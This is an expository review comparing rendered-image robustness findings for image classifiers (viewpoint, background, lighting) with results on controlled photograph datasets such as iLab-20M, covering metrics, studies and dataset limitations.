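# Checking rendered viewpoint, background and lighting findings against controlled photographs

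## How photographs can check findings made on rendered images

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, usually from a fixed list. The best-known list is the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs that researchers use for training and testing. Most classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts millions of numbers inside them until their labels match the ones people gave to the training pictures. To find out what a network relies on, researchers often test it on images that a computer has drawn, or rendered, from a three-dimensional model of an object. A renderer can turn the object, change the background or move the light while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with web photographs. Each property that the experimenter can change alone is a factor, and a rendered sweep is a test that renders the same model repeatedly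 while changing one factor step by step. However, a network trained on photographs may fail on a render simply because the image is not a photograph.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) started with an upright 3D model of a rocking chair and rotated it about its axes. Networks that recognized the upright chair mislabelled it in some of the rotated poses. Even the strongest network in the study mistook a chair for a plow.

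There are three possible explanations for the network's failure to recognize the tipped chair. The chair may be seen from an unfamiliar viewpoint, because nearly every chair in the network's training photographs stands upright on the floor. The network may instead be reacting to the look of the render, with its clean surfaces and simple light, which we will call rendering shift. Or the pose may hide the chair's shape, as when the camera points straight at the underside of the seat and the seat blocks the back from view. A person might also fail to recognize the chair from such an accidental viewpoint.

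Photographing the same chair upright and on its side in the same room would help show whether rendering contributed to the network's failure. If the network also misidentifies the chair in the photograph of it on its side, rendering is not needed to explain the failure. If it identifies the chair correctly, rendering was at least part of the cause. The photographs cannot show whether the network failed because the viewpoint was unfamiliar or because it was accidental, since a chair back hidden in the render is also hidden from a real camera. Distinguishing the two requires testing people on the same images.

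Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and networks on renders of 51 objects, asking them to choose between two names for each image. With unlimited time, people got 98.9% of the turned objects right, so the shape was nearly always visible. Five vision networks fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on turned ones. (Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both images and text, scored 97.7% on the turned objects, so even then the weakness was not universal.) The same five networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects only 10° from upright, so the look of a render does not cause failure by itself.

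The artificial look of rendered images could still cause failure in combination with an unusual pose. A network may recognize an artificial-looking chair in a familiar pose and a photographed chair in a strange pose, but fail on an artificial-looking chair in a strange pose. Photographs of tipped objects can rule this out, which upright renders can't do, however many are tested.

### Why the cause matters

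Training rewards a network for matching labels, so the network can learn any regularity that predicts them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its simplest demonstration is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position, so it scored well on new images with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes moved.

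Ordinary testing doesn't reveal when a network relies on a coincidence in its training images, because researchers usually split one pool of images at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same coincidence. Such a network can fail on images from other sources. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each. A network can also learn to identify cows from the background, such as the grass under them, and miss a cow on a beach.

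Orientation can work this way too. If every training chair stands on its legs, then legs below and a back above predict the label as well as anything about how the chair is built. Relying on orientation does no harm until the scene changes. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) chose the objects in *Strike (with) a Pose* with self-driving cars in mind, and one of their examples is an overturned school bus. Such pictures are rare in any training set, but a self-driving car that encounters an overturned bus has to respond sensibly.

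The remedy for a failure on rendered images depends on its cause. An engineer who blames the viewpoint will collect pictures of overturned buses, but that effort is wasted if the renderer caused the failure.

### Measuring the drop

The basic measure is the drop, in percentage points:

drop = accuracy in the reference condition − accuracy in the changed condition

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network correctly labels 90% of upright renders and 60% of tipped ones, and 95% of upright photographs and 80% of tipped ones. Its accuracy on tipped images is 20 points higher for photographs than for renders, but a 5-point gap is already present for upright images and reflects other differences between the two sets. Tipping lowers accuracy by 30 points on renders and 15 on photographs, so the effect is twice as large on renders, and the 15-point difference between the drops needs an explanation.

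Subtracting accuracies treats a percentage point as equal everywhere on the scale, which is wrong near 100%. A network at 95% has only five errors in a hundred left to remove, so large differences in ability or difficulty show up as only a point or two of accuracy. In the invented numbers, errors rise from 10 to 40 in a hundred on renders and from 5 to 20 on photographs. The error rate quadruples on both kinds of image, although accuracy falls by 30 points on renders and 15 on photographs.

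A common way to address this is to use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and values near 0% and 100% spread out without limit. The rendered scores then fall from 1.28 to 0.25, a drop of 1.03, and the photographed scores fall from 1.64 to 0.84, a drop of 0.80. The drop is still larger for the renders, but only by a factor of about 1.3. If tipping had lowered the photographed scores by the full 1.03, accuracy on the photographs would have ended at 73% instead of 80%.

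Besides being convenient, the probit scale makes trends across models easier to see. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares many models across pairs of test sets, reports much tighter straight-line trends after the transform. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a simple model of why. It assigns each network a skill and each image a difficulty, and assumes that the difficulties in each test set follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the networks' accuracies on two test sets lie on a straight line when both are in probit units. If the sets differ only in average difficulty, every network's accuracy is lower on the harder set by the same probit amount, whatever its starting accuracy.

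Guessing also limits how far accuracy can fall. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, there were two names to choose from, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The networks' fall from 99.6% to 67.1% was about two thirds of the possible drop to that level. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, guessing would give 0.1%. The average drop of 29.5 points that Abbas and Deny found with those labels was therefore a smaller share of the possible drop, even though it was close to the 32.5 points in the other experiment.

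The reference condition also needs checking. Abbas and Deny evaluated about 30 three-dimensional models and kept the 17 that ResNet-50, a widely used older network, labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when they were nearly upright. This selection is reasonable for isolating the effect of pose, but it guarantees high accuracy in the reference condition. Accuracy on a set of photographs that keeps its difficult objects starts lower, so it cannot drop as far.

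### Three tests of agreement

Renders and photographs agree in the weakest sense if accuracy falls on both when the factor changes, by more than chance variation would produce. A stricter test is whether the drops are also similar in size, in percentage points and preferably in probit units too. A finding on renders that disappears, reverses or changes greatly in size on comparable photographs is an artifact of synthesis.

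Photographs can also check whether renders rank effects and networks correctly. If tipping an object over lowers accuracy more than changing its background does on renders, the same should hold on photographs, and the network that loses the least accuracy on renders should also lose the least on photographs. The ranking can hold even when the sizes of the drops differ. For example, renders that doubled every drop would be useless for estimating how often a car will misread an overturned bus, but they would still show which of two networks loses less accuracy. The average drop can also match between renders and photographs while the networks rank differently.

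The most direct check is to compare each render with a matching photograph. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 web photographs that Google's Inception-v3 classifier had mislabelled, five for each of 30 objects, and posed a 3D model to match each one. When the photograph looked unusual, the network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. When it looked ordinary, the network got about 45% of the renders right, so some of the 3D models were easier to recognise than the photographed objects. However, the study started from mislabelled photographs, while the question about the rocking chair starts from a mislabelled render. The 98.3% is also less striking because, for the typical object in the study, the network mislabelled about 97% of randomly posed renders.

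*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) started with renders and checked them against photographs, which is the more useful direction. The researchers had a studio room and a 3D model of it. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that a network had labelled correctly and five that it had not, then recreated the scenes with real objects and photographed them, using a phone app to match the pose. The network's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the render 85% of the time. Since half the chosen renders were successes, unrelated results would have matched about 50% of the time, so this is decent evidence that the rendered failures were real. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose surfaces are hard to reproduce. However, the test covered only one network and one room, and because the researchers chose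 equal numbers of successes and failures, it doesn't show how large the drop in accuracy would be on photographs.

Comparing how networks rank on two sets of images is harder when the sets are scored differently. Torpev and Klein (2022), in *On the Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations for Multi-View Object Classification*, tested 15 networks on pictures warped to imitate a change of view, and then on real photographs of objects from several sides. They trained a small classifier on each network's output to score the warped pictures, but matched each photograph to its nearest neighbour. They report that their main conclusion held in further runs with adapted networks. But if the networks rank differently in the two tests, the cause may be the scoring as much as the images.

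### Ways of photographing under control

Matching photographs to renders one at a time is slow. The alternative is controlled capture, in which people take many photographs of real objects while setting or recording the viewpoint, background and lighting.

The oldest arrangement puts the object on a rotating plate in front of fixed cameras. The early turntable datasets COIL-100 (1996), NORB (2004) and ALOI (2005) are too narrow for this purpose. COIL-100 has one object per category against black, NORB has 50 uniformly painted toys in greyscale, and ALOI has 1,000 objects but few of any one kind. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?*, built the much larger iLab-20M to get past these limits. Its eleven cameras, eight plate positions, five lighting conditions and three focus settings give 1,320 images of each toy on each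 background. The angles are exact and repeatable, but the plate turns about a vertical axis, so it can't tip the object over.

Video is somewhat less precise. For *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) filmed toys and household items from a first-person view while someone turned them by hand, including onto their sides and upside down. In other collections, the object stays still and the camera moves. A drone filmed the objects in OOWL, and people filmed those in CO3D and MVImgNet while walking around them. These multi-view datasets contain many frames of each object from different sides.

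Having crowd workers take photographs to instructions gives even less control. For ObjectNet, people photographed their own household objects in assigned poses and rooms, which gave unusual views in real homes but not exact angles.

Finally, the experimenter can hold the object still and change what surrounds it. *CURE-OR* (Temel, Lee and AlRegib, 2018) contains photographs of each object against five backgrounds, taken with five cameras, and ImageNet-ES varies the light and the camera settings. Such designs suit questions about background and lighting, where moving around the object would also change the viewpoint.

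Six of these collections show each object from several known sides. *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* (2016) gives the counts for iLab-20M, *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) gives those for Toybox, and *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives those for OOWL, CO3D and MVImgNet.

| Collection | Year | Objects | Categories | Images | Factors varied | Left free or missing |
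|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-20M | 2016 | 704 | 15 | almost 22 million | viewpoint, lighting, focus, background | tipped objects |
| Toybox | 2018 | 360 | 12 | 2.3 million | rotation, position | how much the hand covers |
| CURE-OR | 2018 | 100 | 6 | 1 million | orientation, background, camera | angles between the five orientations |
| OOWL | 2019 | 500 | 25 | 120,000 | viewpoint | part of the view sphere |
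| CO3D | 2021 | 18,600 | 50 | 1.5 million | viewpoint | light, room, camera, tipped objects |
| MVImgNet | 2023 | 219,000 | 238 | 6.5 million | viewpoint | light, room, part of the view sphere |

A dataset's total image count can overstate how many photographs were taken. Of the million images in CURE-OR, 12,500 are original photographs, which show 100 objects in five orientations against five backgrounds, taken with five cameras. Software produced the rest from these by removing colour or by adding blur, darkness, noise or the effect of a dirty lens.

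### Photographs as a relative ground truth

A photograph involves no renderer, but it can differ from ordinary scenes in other ways. These differences matter if they change along with the factor being tested.

Photographing toys instead of real objects has a mostly constant effect on a network's score. The vehicles in iLab-20M are miniatures, and the vehicles and animals in Toybox are toys or scale models. A network trained on living giraffes may do badly on a plastic one in any pose, but this also lowers the reference score, so much of the effect cancels out when the drop is calculated. The overall look of a collection has a similar effect. Torpev and Klein point out that the photographs in ALOI are very unlike those in ImageNet, and Borji and colleagues call iLab-20M "synthetic" although every image in it came from a camera.

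*A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (2023) notes that the hand holding a Toybox object often hides part of it. The hidden part can change as the object turns, so comparing two views doesn't cancel out the hand's effect, and a drop in performance between them may come from the hand rather than the viewpoint. Motion blur causes the same problem if one movement is faster than another.

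Backgrounds that match the object can have the opposite effect. In iLab-20M, as *Pose Augmentation* (2020) describes, toy cars sit on printed roads and toy boats on printed water. The background still indicates the right label when the toy is seen from an unusual angle, so a network that uses the background will show a smaller drop in accuracy than the viewpoint alone would cause.

Missing views are the hardest limitation to fix. The RGB-D Object Dataset, another turntable collection, used only three camera heights, and according to Ruan and colleagues, none of OOWL, CO3D and MVImgNet covers the full sphere of directions around an object. A small drop on such photographs may mean the network is robust, or that the photographs leave out the views where it fails. Abbas and Deny ran into this problem when they tested their networks on CO3D and found an average drop of 5.2 points, compared with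 29.5 on renders. The two tests used different categories and baselines, and Abbas and Deny suspected that people walking around an object miss many of the views a renderer can produce.

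## What rendered sweeps reported about viewpoint, background and lighting

Most of the rendered findings that can be checked against photographs come from five studies published from 2018 to 2023. Alcorn and colleagues put vehicles and street objects in random poses, and Leclerc and colleagues placed everyday objects in hundreds of different surroundings. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022), Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell for each of five factors on the same networks. *PUG* (2023), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, reports a similar sweep made with Unreal Engine, which is used to make realistic video games. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues searched for small changes in camera or lighting that made a network fail.

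| Study | Objects and renderer | Networks | Viewpoints | Backgrounds | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | 30 objects, one per category; ModernGL | mainly Inception-v3 | any rotation, with random position and distance | plain grey-brown | white light at three strengths |
| Leclerc and colleagues | 16 categories; Blender | ResNet-18 | random orientation and distance | 408 surroundings | set by the surroundings |
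| Madan and colleagues | 11 categories, 40 objects each; Redner | seven, trained on the renders | any direction, with the camera also tilted and zoomed | constant | one to four coloured lights from any direction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 54 categories, 50 objects each, from the 3D Warehouse library | eleven, partly or fully retrained on renders | 101 orientations | 25 pictures of sky, water, city, home and grass | 101 light colours |
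| *PUG* | 724 objects in 151 categories; Unreal Engine | eleven | six angles about each of three axes, for object and camera | 64 scenes | seven light colours |

### Averages and searches

Researchers can summarise a sweep in two ways. Let θ be one setting of the renderer, such as a camera angle, let Θ be the range of settings, and let c(θ) be 1 if the network labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

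average accuracy = mean of c(θ) over Θ

worst case = smallest c(θ) in Θ

A network that fails at one viewpoint in a hundred has an average accuracy of 99% and a worst-case accuracy of 0%. The average estimates how often errors will occur if all settings are equally likely. From the worst case, we learn only that an error exists somewhere in the range. A search is more informative when it starts from a correctly labelled image and tries nearby settings, because it then measures how large a change is needed to cause an error.

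Checking the two summaries also requires different photographs. A random selection of views can test an average, but it would probably miss a failure that occurs at only one viewpoint in a hundred. Checking a failure found by search means photographing that particular view. Leclerc and colleagues describe their work as mostly about the average case, Madan and colleagues searched for failures, and Alcorn and colleagues did both.

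### Viewpoint

Alcorn and colleagues rotated each object at random about all three axes, moved it around the frame and changed its distance. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of these images correctly. When the objects stood upright and turned about the vertical axis at three fairly short distances, its accuracy averaged 83.2%.

Viewpoint alone doesn't account for the fall from 83% to 3%. The images that the network got right were mostly close-ups, so many of the failures may come from objects that were small in the frame. To separate the factors, the researchers took random poses that the network had labelled correctly and randomly changed one property at a time. Across the objects, changing the distance caused an error in a median of 81% of cases, about as often as tipping the object forwards (83%) or sideways (81%), and more often than turning it about the vertical axis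 (69%).

The networks in *PUG* also did worse on tipped objects than on turned ones. Averaged over the eleven networks, accuracy was 44% on objects turned about the vertical axis, against 26% and 24% on objects tipped in the two other directions. The comparison slightly favours turning, because one of the six turning angles was zero and none of the tipping angles was. But even if the networks had labelled every unturned object correctly, they would have averaged 33% on the other five angles. Turntable photographs therefore omit the rotations that reduced accuracy most.

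*PUG* gives no accuracy for a reference condition, so its figures rank the factors but don't show how much each one lowers accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues do report these drops. They trained each network on renders of objects in one standard setting, then tested it on new objects while changing one factor. In one version, they trained only a single layer added to the unchanged network (a linear probe). In the other, they continued training the whole network (fine-tuning).

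| Factor changed | Average drop with a linear probe | Average drop after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position in the frame | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Light colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The networks were trained on renders, so rendering shift is a less likely explanation for the 50-point drop. However, they learned each category from a single pose, which made every other pose unfamiliar by design. The drop therefore reflects the effect of single-pose training, and ordinary photographs show more varied views.

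The same study also tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, as a zero-shot classifier. In this test, CLIP labelled images by comparing them with text descriptions, with no training on the test categories. Its accuracy fell from 30.1% on the standard renders to 16.0% when the pose changed, a drop of 14 points. After fine-tuning on the standard renders, the drop was 51 points. The low starting accuracy explains only part of the difference, because the drops are still 0.47 and 1.41 in probit units. The zero-shot drops differ from the fine-tuned ones in both size and order, although Ibrahim and colleagues call them comparable. Changing the object's size lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by 11.7 points and changing the background lowered it by 6.5, whereas in the table above the background change caused the slightly larger drop.

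The effect of viewpoint also depends on the object's shape. Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18's accuracy hardly changed with orientation for a tennis ball or a baseball but varied widely for a drill. For a coffee mug, accuracy fell when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network kept the same label for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and adding milk made it more likely to predict "pill bottle". The drop in accuracy therefore came at least partly from what was visible inside the mug. Photographs of an empty mug from above would reproduce the failure without showing that the angle caused it.

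### Background

A background can mislead a network about what the object is or simply make the object harder to pick out. The mug experiment in *3DB* points to the second effect. The researchers rendered the mug in all 408 surroundings. Accuracy was highest with skies, fields and mountains and lowest with indoor and city scenes, although they had expected the mug to do best in places where people keep mugs. Accuracy also tended to fall as the number of edges in the background rose. But the busy scenes contained misleading objects as well as clutter, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. The mug was also a poor choice for a detailed study, because ResNet-18 recognised it only 13.4% of the time even on plain white.

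The researchers tested all 16 objects in 20 of the surroundings. Average accuracy on a scene called "gray pier" was a fifth of that on "factory yard", and the background affected recognition of the orange and the lemon more than that of the tennis ball. Some failures appeared only when factors were combined, so a sweep that changes one factor at a time can't find them. For example, the network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in one brightly lit mountain scene.

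In *3DB*, the picture that forms the background also lights the object. This makes the image more realistic, but it means the difference between the pier and the factory yard combines the effects of background and lighting. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the picture behind the object while keeping the lighting fixed, and found drops of 26 points with a linear probe and 22 after fine-tuning. Their figures are the better ones to compare with photographs in which only the background changes.

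### Lighting

The studies disagree most about lighting. In the sweep by Ibrahim and colleagues, changing the colour of the light lowered accuracy by two or three points, the smallest drop among the five factors. In *PUG*, lighting gave the lowest accuracy of any factor for all eleven networks, averaging 8.5%.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the settings. Six of the seven lights in *PUG* were fully saturated colours, such as pure red or pure blue, which are rare outside a theatre. *PUG* also changed the lights in an opera-house scene, but varied pose and size on a bare salt flat. It doesn't report accuracy for the opera house under white light alone, so the low scores could come from the scene as much as from the colours.

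The small drops in the other study are also uncertain, because its reference set seems to contain only 54 images, one per category. Nearly all of its reference accuracies are multiples of 1/54 or averages of such multiples. At an accuracy near 80%, chance variation in a set of that size is about five points. Averaging over eleven networks doesn't remove it, because they were all tested on the same images. This hardly affects a 50-point drop for pose, but the true value of a two-point drop for light could easily be zero or five.

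Alcorn and colleagues changed the strength of white light instead of its colour. For the median object, the accuracies under bright, medium and dark light differed by at most 2.29 percentage points. They reasonably conclude that poor recognition of strange poses doesn't depend on the lighting. But the result doesn't show that lighting has little effect, because typical accuracy was only 3.09% and had almost no room to fall. A test of lighting needs objects in poses that the network can recognise.

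None of these three sweeps moved the light around the object, which would have changed the shadows and highlights. Madan and colleagues moved the lights and also varied their number, size and colour, but they report failures found by search instead of average drops.

### Small changes found by search

Madan and colleagues trained seven networks on about half a million renders. They placed the camera and lights at random across the whole range they later tested, so no viewpoint was unfamiliar. On new random images of the same objects, ResNet-18 scored 75%, and its errors did not cluster at particular angles.

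They then took images that a network had labelled correctly and searched for small changes to the camera or light that would cause an error. They used an evolutionary search, which tries many slightly different settings, keeps the ones that bring the network closest to an error, and repeats from there. For ResNet-18, the search found an error in 71% of cases by changing the camera and in 42% by changing the light. The average change was 1.8% of the available range for the camera and 6.5% for the light. Camera searches succeeded more often than light searches for all seven networks, which suggests that viewpoint matters more than lighting.

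These results are compatible with an accuracy of 75%, although they sound more alarming. If a quarter of all images are misclassified and the errors are spread evenly, most correctly classified images will be close to a misclassified one. The search shows how the errors are arranged and doesn't imply that there are more of them. The objects were also harder to recognise than real ones because the researchers had replaced every surface with the same plain material, leaving only shape and shading.

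Alcorn and colleagues started from correctly labelled random poses, tried 100 random rotations, and recorded the smallest that caused an error. This was typically 10.3° for turning and 8.0° and 9.2° for the two kinds of tipping. But only about 3% of random poses were correctly labelled to begin with, so many of the starting poses were probably already close to failure. The figures therefore don't mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when it leans by 8°.

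A search can also target a particular wrong label. Alcorn and colleagues chose 50 wrong labels for each object and looked for a pose that would produce each one. For the typical object and label, searches guided by an estimate of which way to move the object succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

Newer networks still have this kind of weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which are both widely used, can change their answer when a photograph shifts by a single pixel. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used single photographs to search for 3D changes to objects that make models fail, then reproduced some of the failures with physical objects. The models that failed included some that answer questions about images in words.

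### Training on varied images

Training a network on more views reduces its errors, as it should if unfamiliar views cause them. The improvement is mostly limited to the objects and categories that the network sees varied. Alcorn and colleagues added renders of their 30 objects in difficult poses to the training set of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. One 3D model per category may be too few for the improvement to carry over to new objects.

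Ibrahim and colleagues had 50 objects per category and varied the share that appeared in many poses during training. The following figures are for a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned:

| Share of training objects shown in varied poses | Accuracy in the standard pose | Accuracy in changed poses | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.9% | 39.8% | 49.1 |
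| 50% | 83.3% | 68.4% | 14.9 |
| 95% | 70.7% | 73.8% | −3.1 |

The drop disappears, but 18 of the 52 points come from lower accuracy in the standard pose, and an engineer might not want that trade. Reporting only the drop would leave this out, so a photographic test of varied training should report both accuracies.

Varying only half of the 54 categories raised the average gap across the five factors to 50 points, from about 20 when nothing varied. The network probably learned to use the variation as a shortcut. If chairs and buses are the only objects tipped over in training, a tipped pose becomes evidence for "chair" or "bus", and a tipped mug gets the wrong label. *PUG* reports a similar result for backgrounds, where showing some animals in every scene lowered accuracy on the others. A ResNet-50 trained on 70 animals in 50 scenes scored 80% in 14 scenes it hadn't seen, and much less when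 it trained on only 30 scenes.

### Differences between networks

The older networks in these studies are mostly convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. Transformers divide the image into patches and combine information across them. The rendered results don't show that either design is generally more robust. In the searches by Madan and colleagues, transformers failed more often than convolutional networks (85% or 86% of camera searches, against 45% to 71%) and also had lower accuracy before the search began. But in *PUG*, a transformer called Swin had the highest accuracy for every factor except texture, while another transformer with slightly better ImageNet accuracy did worse than Swin on all of them.

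Ibrahim and colleagues found that the training method mattered more than the design. After fine-tuning, all eleven networks lost between 46 and 56 points when the pose changed. Losses varied much more when the background changed, from 10 points for a transformer trained on ImageNet-21k to 45 for MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in missing parts of pictures. Training on more images usually helped, but ResNet-50's background drop was 30 points with the larger training set and 18 with the smaller one.

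With a linear probe, MAE had the smallest drop in accuracy when pose changed, 14 points, but its accuracy was only 21% to begin with. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) describes a fairer design, in which the researchers started with objects that the networks recognised well in a normal pose and good light.

### Newer models

Most of the networks in the five studies are now old. By 2024, some models that handled both images and text avoided a large drop in accuracy on turned objects, but not all did. The 2024 experiment by Ollikka and colleagues offered two names for each rendered object. On turned objects, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%, GPT-4o 84.8%, and the best network that handled only images 70.1%. Claude 3 Opus, a model of the same generation as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, fell from 92.2% on upright objects to 45.8% on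 turned ones, no better than guessing.

*Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?* (2024) reports a test in which models matched 3D shapes. They did well when only the orientation or only the material changed, and worse when both did. All the models scored well above the 33% guessing rate but below the average person. Tests that change one factor at a time may therefore make current models look more robust than they are.

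Most rendered tests from 2025 and 2026 measure abilities other than object recognition. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) used 60 scenes, each rendered from 20 directions, to test whether models could tell left from right from another viewer's position. Models were almost perfect when the camera shared that viewer's direction and got worse quickly as the two directions diverged. The questions in *Ultimate3D* (2026) are about which way an object faces and where the camera is. In its published examples, a fine-tuned version of the open model Gemma 4 answered better than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model can fail both tests while recognising every object, so neither shows whether the earlier drops in recognition under changes of pose remain.

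*BYO-Eval* (2025) rendered chess and poker scenes in Blender with adjustable camera, light and blur. It also included a small check against photographs, comparing models' answers on 80 real and synthetic images. The correlation was above 0.9 for six of the eight models. This is encouraging for these tabletop scenes, but even with a high correlation, performance could still drop by different amounts on photographs and renders.

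The largest recent sweeps are in robotics. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests, in simulation, models that turn camera images and an instruction in everyday language into a robot's movements. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 task variants in *LIBERO-Plus*, including 1,599 with a changed camera, 1,142 with changed light and 1,076 with changed backgrounds. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4% of tasks with a changed camera, 88.7% with changed light and 93.3% with changed backgrounds. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports corresponding rates of 60.9%, 86.8% and 94.1% for a newer model, although the best competitor reached 75.8% with a changed camera.

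Varied training also helps with camera changes. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained with one camera position succeeded in 16.8% of the changed-camera tasks, and training on varied positions raised this to 74.7%. The new positions don't have to match the training ones exactly. In *G³VLA* (2026), a standard model trained on 16 camera positions succeeded in 86.1% of tasks from those positions and 80.6% from eight new ones.

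However, a robot's performance is an imperfect measure of recognition. When the camera moves, the robot must recalculate where to reach, even if it still recognises every object. This probably exaggerates the effect of viewpoint compared with lighting and background.

### Claims for photographs to test

The rendered studies lead to six claims:

- Unusual poses cause large drops. Alcorn and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues and *PUG* support this, and tipping does more harm than turning. The size is disputed, and the Gemini 1.5 models in the two-name test lost very little.
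- Small changes found by search cause errors, even among familiar views. The main evidence comes from Madan and colleagues. Average drops can neither confirm nor refute it.
- Background changes lower accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues and Leclerc and colleagues agree on this, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the network, and it is unclear how much comes from clutter and how much from misleading context.
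- Lighting matters less than pose. Ibrahim and colleagues, Madan and colleagues and the robot tests support this. *PUG* points the other way, with extreme colours and a different scene.
- Varied training data reduces the drops. All the training experiments found some benefit, but it carried over poorly to new objects when there was one model per category, and to categories that had not varied.
- Some families of networks are more robust than others. This is the weakest of the six, because the studies rank convolutional networks and transformers differently and the networks often started from different accuracies.

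## iLab-20M: toy vehicles on a turntable

The photographs in iLab-20M vary viewpoint and lighting separately on hundreds of toy vehicles, so they could show directly whether changing the pose lowers accuracy more than changing the light, as most of the rendered studies found. The first experiments on them instead measured what a network's inner layers retain about each factor and which kinds of variation are useful in training images. Both give indirect evidence of how the factors rank in their effect on accuracy.

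### The rig

A toy stands on a printed sheet on a circular plate 14 inches across. An arch over the plate holds eleven webcams, and there is a lamp at each corner of the table. A motor turns the plate 45° at a time, which gives eight positions. Either one lamp is on or all four are, which gives five lighting conditions, and each camera takes pictures at three focus settings. For one toy on one sheet, that makes:

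8 rotations × 11 cameras × 5 lighting conditions × 3 focus settings = 1,320 images

The researchers repeated this on about 23 different sheets for the average toy, which is how 704 toys yielded almost 22 million images. (Leksut, in *iLab-2M*, a description of a smaller subset, counts 718 toys.)

Rotating the turntable changes the azimuth, and switching cameras changes the elevation, although some later papers call the camera angles azimuths too. Borji and colleagues switched off automatic exposure and white balance, so the cameras didn't compensate for changes in the light. Four lamps give more light than one, so the five lighting conditions differ in brightness as well as direction.

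In *iLab-20M* (2016), the published version of their 2015 paper, Borji, Izadi and Itti call any staged image "synthetic", whether photographed or rendered, and contrast such images with pictures from the web. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), which tests networks on combinations missing from their training images, calls a subset of the iLab-20M photographs a "natural image dataset". The second description is more useful for comparisons with renders.

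The background sheets are a bigger problem than the name. They consist of 125 satellite pictures, printed at the scale of the toys, and seven plain colours. The satellite pictures used for each toy are only those that suit its category, so the background depends on the label and the collection can't cleanly measure how much a misleading background lowers accuracy. The plain sheets don't indicate the label, but Borji and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

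*Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), which presents images recorded by a humanoid robot, criticizes iLab-20M more broadly. It acknowledges that iLab-20M is much more varied than earlier turntable datasets, but argues that it shares their limitations because its setting is so strictly controlled.

### What AlexNet's layers retain

Borji and colleagues experimented on AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and is far weaker than current networks. AlexNet passes an image through five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones, the last of which produces the label. The researchers compared pool5, the output of the convolutional part, with fc7, the second fully connected layer.

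They took photographs of boats, buses, tanks and UFOs and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to identify one factor, such as which lamps were on. The accuracy of this readout shows how much information about the factor remains in the layer. The results for pool5 were:

| Factor | Possible answers | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy of the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 5 | 20% | 100% |
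| Rotation of the plate | 8 | 12.5% | 77% |
| Camera | 11 | 9% | 62% |

Borji and colleagues explain the order by geometry. Changing the camera changes the toy's outline, which makes the angle complicated to work out, while changing the lamp does not affect the outline. That is plausible, but the spacing of the settings probably matters too. Eleven cameras on a semicircle are at most about 18° apart on average, compared with 45° between turntable positions, so neighbouring cameras are easier to confuse. The perfect score for lighting may not depend on the toy, because each lamp also brightens its own side of the printed sheet.

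A follow-up test fits both explanations. The researchers trained the readout on the same four categories and then tested it on Formula 1 cars, which were not in its training data. Accuracy stayed the same for lighting but fell for rotation and camera.

The readout measures the information available to later layers, which may not use it. A layer can therefore contain enough information to identify the lamp while the label stays the same under every lamp, so the 100% doesn't show that AlexNet is sensitive to lighting.

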